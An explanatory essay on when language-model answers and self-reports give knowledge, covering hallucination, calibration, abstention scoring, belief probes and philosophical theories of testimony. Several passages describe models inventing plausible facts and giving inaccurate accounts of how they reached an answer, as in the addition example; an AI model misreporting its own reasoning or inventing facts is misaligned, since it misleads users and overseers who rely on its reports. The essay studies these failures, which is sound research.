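# The reliability of language models by subject, and whether their answers and self-reports give knowledge

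## What does it take to learn something from a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people ask questions they would otherwise take to a reference book, a search engine or a better-informed friend. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. The report called the abilities of these systems "jagged" because the same system could match specialists on a hard examination and fail at a basic task.

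A language model is therefore an informant, or source of information, whose reliability varies by subject. Experiments can measure how often its answers are right in each subject. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, addresses whether a right answer gives the user knowledge.

### How a model produces an answer

Developers first pre-train a model by adjusting its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. In post-training, human raters score the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights again to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can replace the rater. When a user asks something, the model generates its reply one token at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering,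 and many products also let the model search the web or use other tools. If it has no such tool, the model computes a likely reply from its weights without looking anything up.

Training can make a model fluent without making what it writes true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pre-training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, but a model whose training text never included the date can still write a well-formed sentence that gives one.

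In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Post-training reduces them, but it can also encourage them. Human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, so they may score a fluent invention above an admission of ignorance. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another cause, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found by tracing the internal workings of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit makes the model decline to answer by default, and a competing signal for familiar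 names switches that circuit off. When the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the signal can still fire, and the model makes something up.

A sign of truth has to turn up more often with true answers than with false ones. Good prose turns up with both.

### Whether the model knows, whether the user learns, and whether the output is evidence

Suppose a model gives Paris as the capital of France. We can ask whether the model knows this, whether a user comes to know it by believing the answer, and whether the output is good evidence that Paris is the capital. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, usually because they assume that a source must know things if we can learn from it.

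*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning something from a language model doesn't prove that the model knows it. A reader can learn from a dictionary, though it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. A walker can learn which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, though the snow certainly knows nothing. Both carry information, and a model may do no more than that. On most views, showing that the model knows something would also require showing that it has beliefs.

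An output can also be evidence for a claim without giving knowledge of it. An output is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. A sound forecast of a 70% chance of rain is good evidence for rain, but reading it isn't enough to know that it will rain. Even a false output can be evidence. If a thermometer always reads five degrees too high, someone who knows this can work out the exact temperature from its reading.

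One can therefore judge a model's outputs without first settling what goes on inside it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a chatbot with no access to the tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, its assertion is unsupported. That is a fault in the output whether or not the chatbot has a mind, and even if the package does arrive on Tuesday.

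### Knowledge, justification and reliability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional account, on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Justification means good support, such as evidence or sound reasoning. This condition is meant to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck.

Suppose a user asks a model for a distant cousin's birthday, which appears nowhere in the model's training text. The model outputs 10 September, which has about one chance in 365 of being right, and it happens to be correct. The user now has a true belief about the cousin's birthday but does not know the date.

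Philosophers widely agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, though they explain it differently. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, report one view that a guess is not really a belief and another that it lacks justification. Only the second view helps here, because the user did not guess. The user fully believes the date, but the model's output was unsupported.

Even justification may not be enough. Suppose the user has relied on this model for months for capitals, grammar and recipes, and has rarely caught a mistake. That gives the user some reason to trust it, so the belief about the cousin now seems justified as well as true, but it is still true by luck. The philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases with this structure in 1963, and most epistemologists since have held that knowledge requires more than justified true belief. A popular candidate for the extra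 condition is safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false.

Reliability is the share of true results that a process gives over some range of cases. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, a theory known as process reliabilism. Eyesight and memory mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones, and on Goldman's theory this difference is why we count beliefs from eyesight and memory as justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that the required share is vague, though it can be less than 100% and must presumably be well above 50%. The theory is easy to apply to machines, because anyone can count a model's right answers without deciding whether it has a mind. But the result depends heavily on which range of cases is counted.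 "Asking this model a question" may be a very reliable process while "asking this model for a private person's birthday" is a very unreliable one, and the user with the cousin was doing both.

### Outputs about the world and self-reports

Models also produce self-reports, which are statements about themselves, such as that they are sure of an answer or that they reached it by certain steps. In practice, self-reports differ from outputs about the world mainly in how anyone could check them.

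A language model can give a correct answer and still misdescribe how it reached it. Claude gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, which anyone can confirm. Asked how it got there, it describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. But when Anthropic's researchers traced the computation, they found that one internal path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two then combined. Checking the arithmetic could not have exposed this mismatch. Finding it took specialised tools, which the researchers say capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

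Many of a model's claims about the world can be checked against an independent answer that already exists, but researchers usually have to create one to check its self-reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this by giving a model preferences they had chosen. They trained it to make choices on behalf of invented characters, for instance between washing machines that differed in noise and price, using hidden numerical weights for each feature. Then they asked the model to state the weights. Partway through training, its choices already followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), but its stated weights barely matched its choices (0.25), so its skill at the task was poor evidence of skill at describing it. After further training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained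 it to report the weights.

Atkinson and colleagues also say that a self-report should be accurate and should arise from the process it describes. A model could describe itself correctly merely because such descriptions are common in its training text. To test whether a report arises from the process, researchers have to intervene in the model. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers made a change at a known position inside the model on some trials and left it alone on others, then compared the model's reports with what they had done.

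This division has exceptions. Some outputs about the world can't be checked against a known answer either. For example, there may never be a test that shows whether a model recommended the right strategy for a firm. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) is about when a decision-maker may rely on a model in that situation. Some self-reports, meanwhile, are easy to check. If a model reports that it cannot translate Māori, a user can ask it to translate a Māori passage.

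### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and abstention

Research on models as informants often uses four measures. All four can be defined with one invented set of ten answers, each with a confidence given by the model.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right, here six out of ten, or 60%.

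Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. This model is perfectly calibrated on the set, because four of the five answers given with 80% confidence are right, and so are two of the five given with 40%. In practice, ten answers are far too few to establish calibration. Earlier research found larger models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

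Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The table yields 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

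A model can have either of these properties without the other. If it had stated 60% for all ten answers, its calibration would still be perfect, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its stated confidence would not help a user choose which answers to double-check. Its AUROC would be 1 if it had stated 99% for the six right answers and 90% for the four wrong ones, even though every answer it gave 90% would be wrong.

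In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers interfered with the internal computation of eight models on some trials, used sham interference on others, and then asked for a report. Confidence separated right reports from wrong ones better than chance in only two of the eight models, and the best AUROC was a modest 0.647. The model with that score reported no change on every trial, so its reports alone were useless, but its confidence averaged 0.858 on the sham trials and 0.620 on the real ones.

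Abstaining means declining to answer or replying "I don't know." Suppose the model in the table abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. It then answers five of the ten questions and gets four right. Its errors fall from four to one, and its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 80%, but its accuracy over all ten drops from 60% to 40%. A test that counts only right answers would therefore rank the model lower for abstaining. If the test also deducted a point for each error, the model would score higher by abstaining, with three points (4 − 1) instead of two (6 − 4). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular tests give no credit for abstaining, and they propose stating the penalty for errors in the question.

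The effect is large in practice. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right, and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right, and got 26% wrong. The older model got slightly more questions right, but only about 24% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with about 46% for the newer model.

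### A correct average that misleads

All of these measures are averages over a set of questions, but a user usually wants to know about one question. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a user asks a model 900 common questions and 100 obscure ones, and it answers 99% of the common ones and 59% of the obscure ones correctly.

> 900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.59 = 891 + 59 = 950

The model answers 95% of the user's 1,000 questions correctly. If someone drew one of them blindly, 95% would be the right confidence to have in the model's answer.

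Now the user sees that the question is obscure. Going by the average, the user expects one error in twenty, but the model gets 41 in a hundred obscure questions wrong, about eight times as many. Obscure questions are a tenth of what this user asks and account for 41 of the 50 errors, so a user who mostly remembers the common questions will remember a model that hardly ever fails. The 95% also depends as much on what this user asks as on the model. If half the questions were obscure, the same model would be right 79% of the time.

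The model's stated confidence may not reveal the problem. If it stated 95% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated over the thousand questions as a whole but badly overconfident on each obscure one.

An answer that is right 59% of the time can still be useful. If the obscure question is about a birthday, the output raises the chance of one particular date from about 0.3% to 59%, which is strong evidence. It is a good reason to check the date in a parish register, but not to treat it as settled. The 59% figure may also be wrong for a particular question, since accuracy may differ as much between obscure questions about chemistry and obscure questions about cousins as it does between common and obscure questions. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right grouping the generality problem.

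## Does a language model know what it says?

For someone with an obscure question, knowing whether a model knows the answer would be more useful than knowing its average accuracy on obscure questions. Researchers often write as though they could find this out. In a common test, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues object that a model may fill in Berlin there but Hamburg when someone rewords the sentence. They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what to test in a model under each one.

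### Five definitions and their tests

The shortest definition treats knowledge as true belief but sets a demanding standard for belief. A model believes a claim only if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are mammals and that they have fur, which is consistent with the claim. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under this definition the model does not know that they are.

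This is a severe standard. Plenty of people who know what a platypus is would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing all its theorems. Under a looser definition, drawn from J. L. Austin, a true belief counts as knowledge if it leads to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters. Llama meets this definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" holds for nearly every mammal.

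The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief, so we need to find what supports the model's answer, such as training text that plainly states it or a sound chain of reasoning. When the researchers asked Llama for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and noted the exception. They found the steps correct and credited the model with knowledge. That conclusion seems too quick, because correct steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. For example, carrying the one is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but Claude had added them differently.

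Linda Zagzebski's definition of knowledge requires a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, meaning that the believer reaches the truth because they were aiming at it. In one of her examples, a careful judge convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence, but someone secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man only by luck. For a model to meet this definition, we would have to show that the model recalled an answer rather than guessed it, perhaps by tracing the answer to training text that the model can distinguish from unreliable text. Fierro and colleagues say that how to do this is still an open question.

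Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is basic and cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model knows a claim when the claim is in its "knowledge bank", but they found no study that identified such a component. If the bank is whatever the model outputs, the model knows everything it says, including the falsehoods. Williamson would not accept that, because he holds that only truths can be known.

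The researchers also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists, to rate each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

| Knowledge as | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
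| Belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that yields correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| A basic, unanalysable state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

The survey's wording may have affected some of these figures. The survey didn't mention that the true-belief definition requires believing everything that follows, and its version of the predictive definition used the word "useful", which may have put people off.

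Only 11% of the philosophers thought that the language models of 2024 knew anything, and 54% thought they did not. Among the computer scientists, 34% thought they did and 31% thought they did not. More people in both groups accepted that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two professions disagree because they prefer slightly different definitions of knowledge. But both gave most support to the same two definitions, justification and virtue, so they probably also disagree about whether models meet them. Every definition except Williamson's requires belief, which is the most disputed condition.

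### Looking for beliefs inside a model

We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick is true. This test doesn't work on a language model, which can't collect the money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking instead at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Researchers read these with a probe, a separate program trained to tell from the activations alone whether the sentence is true. Because a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, the paper sets four standards for calling what the probe finds a belief: accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

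Accuracy means that the representation mostly marks true statements as true, at least on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. One early probe scored over 80% on common facts, but its test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the score fell to between 40% and 60%, which is close to chance. The probe had detected some feature that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

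Coherence means that the representation treats a statement and its rewording alike, and a statement and its negation as opposites. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation must treat "the number is even" and "the number is not even" as opposites. Coherence alone doesn't show that a representation tracks truth, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.

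A model uses a representation if the representation affects its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Such tests exist for simple true-or-false questions, but not yet for a wide range of tasks.

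Uniformity means that the same representation, read in the same way, works across domains. Suppose a probe separates true from false statements about where cities are but fails on everything else. It may have found a belief, or it may have found a record of which place names tend to appear together in text, which would sort statements about cities nearly as well. More geography questions of the same kind won't distinguish these explanations, but success on arithmetic and medicine would make the second hard to sustain. Beliefs from different domains also have to work together, as when a traveller subtracts one time in a timetable from another.

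The evidence on uniformity is mixed at best. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They also say uniformity is partly a practical requirement. Researchers most want to read a model's beliefs where they don't know the right answer, and a method that has to be developed again for each domain can't help them there. Better tools may show that a representation that now looks scattered follows a rule.

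If a model represents truth differently across subjects, that is stronger evidence against a single store of beliefs than against beliefs about cities. We don't require a person's brain to store geography and arithmetic in the same way. But people show their beliefs in many other ways, while probing a model's internal states may provide most of our evidence about whether it has beliefs.

### Degrees of belief

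Beliefs also come in degrees, and researchers often report how confident a model is. They ask it to rate its confidence as a number, ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, or use the probabilities it computes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that any of these methods reveals a model's degrees of belief, even if it has them.

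When a model states its confidence as a number, that number comes from a weighted random draw, so a second attempt can give a different one. Repeating a question and counting the answers might give a steadier estimate, but the count depends on settings that the user controls. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts, perhaps its confidence is about 95%. A different temperature setting could change that count, because temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens.

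Suppose a model gives one of two single-token answers a probability of 75% at the standard temperature of 1, which is odds of 3 to 1. A temperature of T raises those odds to the power 1/T:

> T = 0.5: odds of 3² = 9 to 1, or 90%
>
> T = 2: odds of √3 ≈ 1.73 to 1, or 63%

The model's weights are the same in each case, so its beliefs presumably are too. Keeling and Street accept that researchers could avoid this distortion by sampling at the training temperature without restricting which tokens can be drawn. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect the strength of a belief.

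Reading the probabilities directly raises another problem, because they belong to tokens, while beliefs are about whole claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?", adding up the probabilities of every way of assenting, and dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent. If "yes" and its equivalents get 60% and "no" and its equivalents get 20%, the degree of belief in p is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

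Keeling and Street reject a formula of this kind because it ignores replies such as "probably", which surely bear on how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such replies on purpose, so that researchers can check separately whether a model's hedges match its degree of belief. That is a reasonable answer about hedges, but it doesn't address the other complaint, that the probabilities change when someone rewords the question. It is hard to see why researchers should trust one wording over another.

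A model's stated confidence can still be useful if it is well calibrated, whatever lies behind the number.

### Do a model's beliefs hold up?

We would hesitate to call something a belief if it disappeared at the next remark. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this with probes in 12 models. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also leave open that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo would then be more fragile. To measure the stability of a belief P, the researchers paired it with each other claim x that the model did not reject, and probed the statement "Given x, P":

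> stability of P = claims x that leave P above the belief threshold / all claims x paired with P

A stability score of 1 means that no other claim dislodges the belief. The typical model averaged 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for which medicines treat which conditions. A belief's strength alone predicted less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones shifted more in 83.3% of model-domain pairs.

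The study is good evidence that the stability of a model's beliefs depends on the subject. It is weaker evidence that they are beliefs at all, because it defines a belief as whatever the probe classifies as true. A stable belief can also be wrong.

A believer should also change their mind for good reasons. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older OpenAI models questions along with passages of evidence. With a helpful passage, GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 85% to 94%, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 84%. With an irrelevant passage, its confidence fell to 71% and its accuracy to 53%, though neither should have changed. On mathematical word problems, a misleading passage raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o responded more sensibly to the misleading passages, with its confidence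 falling from 92% to 88%. If Keeling and Street are right about stated confidence, we learn less from these results about belief than about how badly a model's outputs can respond to evidence.

### A different kind of knowledge

Human belief may be the wrong guide to whether a language model knows anything. In a 2024 paper, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", by which they mean success at predicting tokens in a given kind of task. On their account, a model that summarises well has inferred something about the structure of summarising. That structure may reflect real-world things and processes, and to that extent the model might also have some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They concede that this last step takes a leap of faith.

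Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply in *LLMs don't know anything* that a map does not know the way home. People know things and use maps to find their way, and a language model is likewise a tool with no tasks of its own. They add that prediction doesn't amount to understanding. Someone who watches green, yellow and red light repeat on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside causes the sequence or what would change it. In their view, people learn about causes by acting in the world and seeing what changes.

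The traffic-light case is a strong objection to inferring from prediction alone that a model understands causes. It applies better to pre-training than to post-training with automatic checks on code, because that post-training depends on the effects of what the model produced. Goddu and colleagues could still reply that the task belongs to the developers. The disagreement would then be about whether a knower needs purposes of its own, which no test of a model's answers will settle.

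In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies denied that neural networks could have it. People have something like it when they follow grammar rules they can't state. One condition is that all the outputs a rule covers must share an internal cause, and researchers can look for such a cause without deciding whether the model has purposes.

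### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with no concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. On this view, a system designed to produce likely text is indifferent to truth even when its text is true. Such a system would not meet the virtue definition of knowledge.

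The best reply distinguishes what developers trained a system to do from how it does it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

Hofweber and colleagues think this isn't enough for belief. They argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. For example, it's a mistake to believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but not to imagine it. In a model trained only to predict text, a false representation that improves prediction isn't defective. But if developers then reward truthful answers, representing the truth can become part of the function of the model's internal states, and those states can then be beliefs.

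How well training makes a language model answer truthfully depends on what its developers reward. Human raters can reward only what they believe is true, so a fluent mistake can earn a high score. An automatic check on a calculation is much harder to fool. The charge that language models are indifferent to truth is therefore weaker for arithmetic than for subjects where raters can't easily spot an error.

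### If a model knows in some domains only

A language model may well have knowledge in some domains and not in others, in which case we can only say whether it knows what it says about a particular subject. Evidence that a model knows where cities are would not show that it knows which drug treats which disease, and testing a probe on statements about cities would not show that it works on statements about drugs. The boundaries between domains also need not match school subjects. Marks and Tegmark's results showed a division within geography, between statements that a city is in a country and statements that it is not.

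A user doesn't have to wait for researchers to map those boundaries. Jennifer Lackey has described speakers who pass on knowledge of things they don't believe, and if she is right, a model's lack of belief need not stop a user from learning from it. A model could also know which drug is right and still name the wrong one, since, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, true beliefs would improve its performance whether it aimed to inform or to deceive. The patient's concern is how often the model's answers about drugs are correct.

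## Can a person gain knowledge by trusting a model's answer?

A patient can learn from a doctor which drug to take without knowing how the drug works. Much of what people know about history, science and one another also comes from being told, which philosophers call testimony. Philosophers have long disputed what makes it reasonable to believe what another person says, and what must be true of the speaker for the hearer to gain knowledge. They had human speakers in mind, but we can ask whether a language model meets the same conditions.

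### Evidence or default trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts two people who tell you that your favourite team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, and the other is a stranger. You are clearly justified in believing the friend, but the main theories of testimony disagree about whether you are justified in believing the stranger.

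Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Some ask for evidence that what people say is mostly true. It is hard to see how anyone could gather such evidence without relying on other people's word, and an overall figure would hide large differences between subjects. Your friends are probably excellent informants about which music they like but worse ones about politics. Local reductionists therefore ask for evidence about a particular speaker on a particular occasion, including how reliable that speaker is on the subject.

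This suits language models, whose reliability varies widely by subject. A user who has often checked a model's Spanish verb forms against a grammar book has evidence for trusting it on the next verb, but not on Spanish inheritance law. Users who can't judge a legal answer most need evidence of the model's reliability in law, but they can't build up a record of its legal answers themselves. They could look up how the model did on a published law test, but they would then be trusting the testers, and a strict reductionist would want evidence that the testers are reliable.

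Critics say that local reductionism demands too much of ordinary hearers. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without any record of their parents' accuracy. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by.

Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have an unanswered reason for doubt. Opponents reply that this permits gullibility. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report but would be foolish to believe it.

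Reid thought default trust was reasonable because people naturally tend to tell the truth and hearers have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. Neither point applies easily to a language model. Its tendency to give true answers depends on how developers trained it, and a sense for when people are untrustworthy is of little use with a chatbot. Most users also already have a reason for doubt, because models are widely known to make things up. That reason is strong when the question is about a private person's birthday and weak when it is about the capital of France. A non-reductionist who takes it seriously will require much the same as a local reductionist does, namely that users have some reason to think the model is good on the subject.

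### Speakers who do not believe what they say

On a traditional view, testimony transmits knowledge, so a hearer can come to know something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. If so, nobody can gain knowledge from the testimony of a model that knows nothing. Lackey argued against this view in her 2008 book *Learning from Words*, mainly with examples.

In an example of Lackey's, Stella is a devout creationist who teaches fourth grade. She accepts that the evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, but her faith keeps her from believing it. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so after some research she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her. Lackey holds that the pupils know this, although Stella does not because she doesn't believe it.

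Her other speaker, Bertha, has a brain lesion that makes her consistently mistake one animal for another, so that whenever she sees a deer she believes it is a horse. She also misreports her beliefs about animals just as consistently, and the two faults cancel out. After seeing a deer and taking it for a horse, she says she saw a deer. Lackey thinks that people can learn from Bertha's statements about these animals, which are always right even though her beliefs are always wrong.

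Lackey concludes that to gain knowledge, a hearer needs reliable statements from the speaker, whatever the speaker believes, and some positive reason to accept them. A positive reason isn't enough if the speaker is unreliable. In a further example, Fred's trustworthy friend Helen tells him that Pauline is reliable about birds, so he believes what Pauline says about the albatross. Fred is being reasonable, but he doesn't gain knowledge, because Pauline is in fact hopeless about birds.

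A model that gives the textbook account of human evolution resembles Stella, and if Lackey is right, a reader can learn from it whether or not it has beliefs. A model would resemble Bertha if its internal states misrepresented the world but its answers were correct. Researchers who probed it for beliefs would find mostly false ones, but users could safely ignore that finding. The most common position is Fred's, in which someone has excellent reasons to trust a model, which has served them well for months, but asks it about a subject on which it performs poorly.

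The comparison with Stella holds only on subjects where a model's statements are as dependable as a conscientious teacher's. If Stella didn't know a date she needed for her lesson, she would look it up or leave it out, whereas a model might make one up.

In *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, Faulkner (2009) does not think these examples refute the traditional view. He argues that Stella's pupils gain knowledge because she connects them to biologists who do know about evolution. Carter and Nickel discuss the same objection in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Faulkner's explanation would also apply to a reader who learns biology from a model, since biologists wrote much of the text behind its answer. But it would not apply to a programmer who learns from a model that line 40 of a new program contains an error, because nobody knew that before.

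Faulkner says that Bertha's hearers do learn from her, but only as they would from a thermometer. They have evidence that her words reliably indicate which animal she saw, so they can infer the animal from what she says. He adds that Lackey's whole theory amounts to this kind of inference, which makes it a sophisticated form of reductionism. That may be a fair objection to her account of human conversation, but people can still learn from a model this way, just as they gain knowledge from a thermometer.

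A third example from Lackey is harder to answer in these ways. A doctor wrongly tells a patient that eye drops will make her sight unreliable for hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and tells a friend. She doesn't know that there was a badger, because she wasn't entitled to trust her eyes. Her friend, who never heard the warning, does seem to know. Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, considers this the clearest case against the traditional view, because the speaker is sincere and nobody earlier in the chain knows about the badger. Yu concludes that a hearer needs a sound route to the truth, which a speaker's knowledge can provide, but so can reliable institutions and safeguards. For a model, the route would include its training text, its post-training and any checks on its answer before the user sees it.

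### Craig's good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig asked why people would need a concept of knowledge at all. As Kusch and McKenna (2018) explain in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, Craig imagines a small community whose members depend on one another for information and so need a way to flag good informants. He proposes that the concept of knowledge grew out of this need. The story is a simplified model of something people still do every day, not an account of prehistory.

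In the simplest version of Craig's account, a good informant has six features. He does not treat them as a strict definition, because people can use the concept when some are missing. A chatbot has some of these features in every domain and others only in some.

| A good informant is | A chatbot |
|---|---|
| As likely to be right on the question as the inquirer needs | Varies with the question |
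| Honest | Disputed, since honesty seems to require beliefs |
| Able to make the inquirer believe the answer | Usually, whether or not the answer is right |
| Available here and now | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes |
| Recognisable as a good informant on the question | Often not |

To recognise a good informant, an inquirer needs some detectable feature that correlates closely with being right. Being at the top of a tree, for example, may mark someone as a good informant about whether a tiger is approaching the village, but not about which berries are poisonous. Chatbots give no equally visible sign of which questions they answer correctly, and the philosopher P. D. Magnus has argued that readers can't tell when to believe a chatbot by using the strategies they apply to familiar sources.

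Craig's concept is therefore relative to a question from the start. At first it is also relative to an inquirer, because someone choosing a film needs less certainty than someone choosing a drug. That dependence weakens as people begin to recommend informants to each other. A recommendation has to satisfy the person receiving it, so the standard rises as an informant is recommended to more people. Eventually the concept describes someone reliable enough for even a very demanding inquirer, who won't accept being right by luck. But it remains relative to a question, since Craig still describes that person as a good informant on whether some particular thing is so. Nothing in Craig's account justifies calling a model "reliable" without naming a subject.

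Other philosophers think the concept of knowledge serves a different purpose from identifying good informants, such as signalling that an inquiry can stop. People also say that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun, though nobody intends to ask him about it, which suggests that they use the concept for more than finding informants. Kusch and McKenna reply that the concept can have several functions. For someone consulting a model, identifying a good informant and signalling that an inquiry can stop are similar functions, because a good informant's answer lets the inquirer stop looking.

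### Testimony or an instrument reading?

When a car's navigation system announces that a road is closed, the driver believes it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, asks whether the driver has received testimony. Most theories of testimony imply that the driver has not. They require a speaker who intends to inform, who is responsible for the truth of what they say, and whom a hearer can trust in the full sense, which includes being open to betrayal. As Sanford Goldberg puts it, if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program.

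Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify, and resists treating a model's output as an instrument reading. According to Ganapini (2021), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*, part of Wheeler's case is that people already respond to robots as honest or deceitful. If people form bonds of trust with robots, robots may in effect become participants in testimony.

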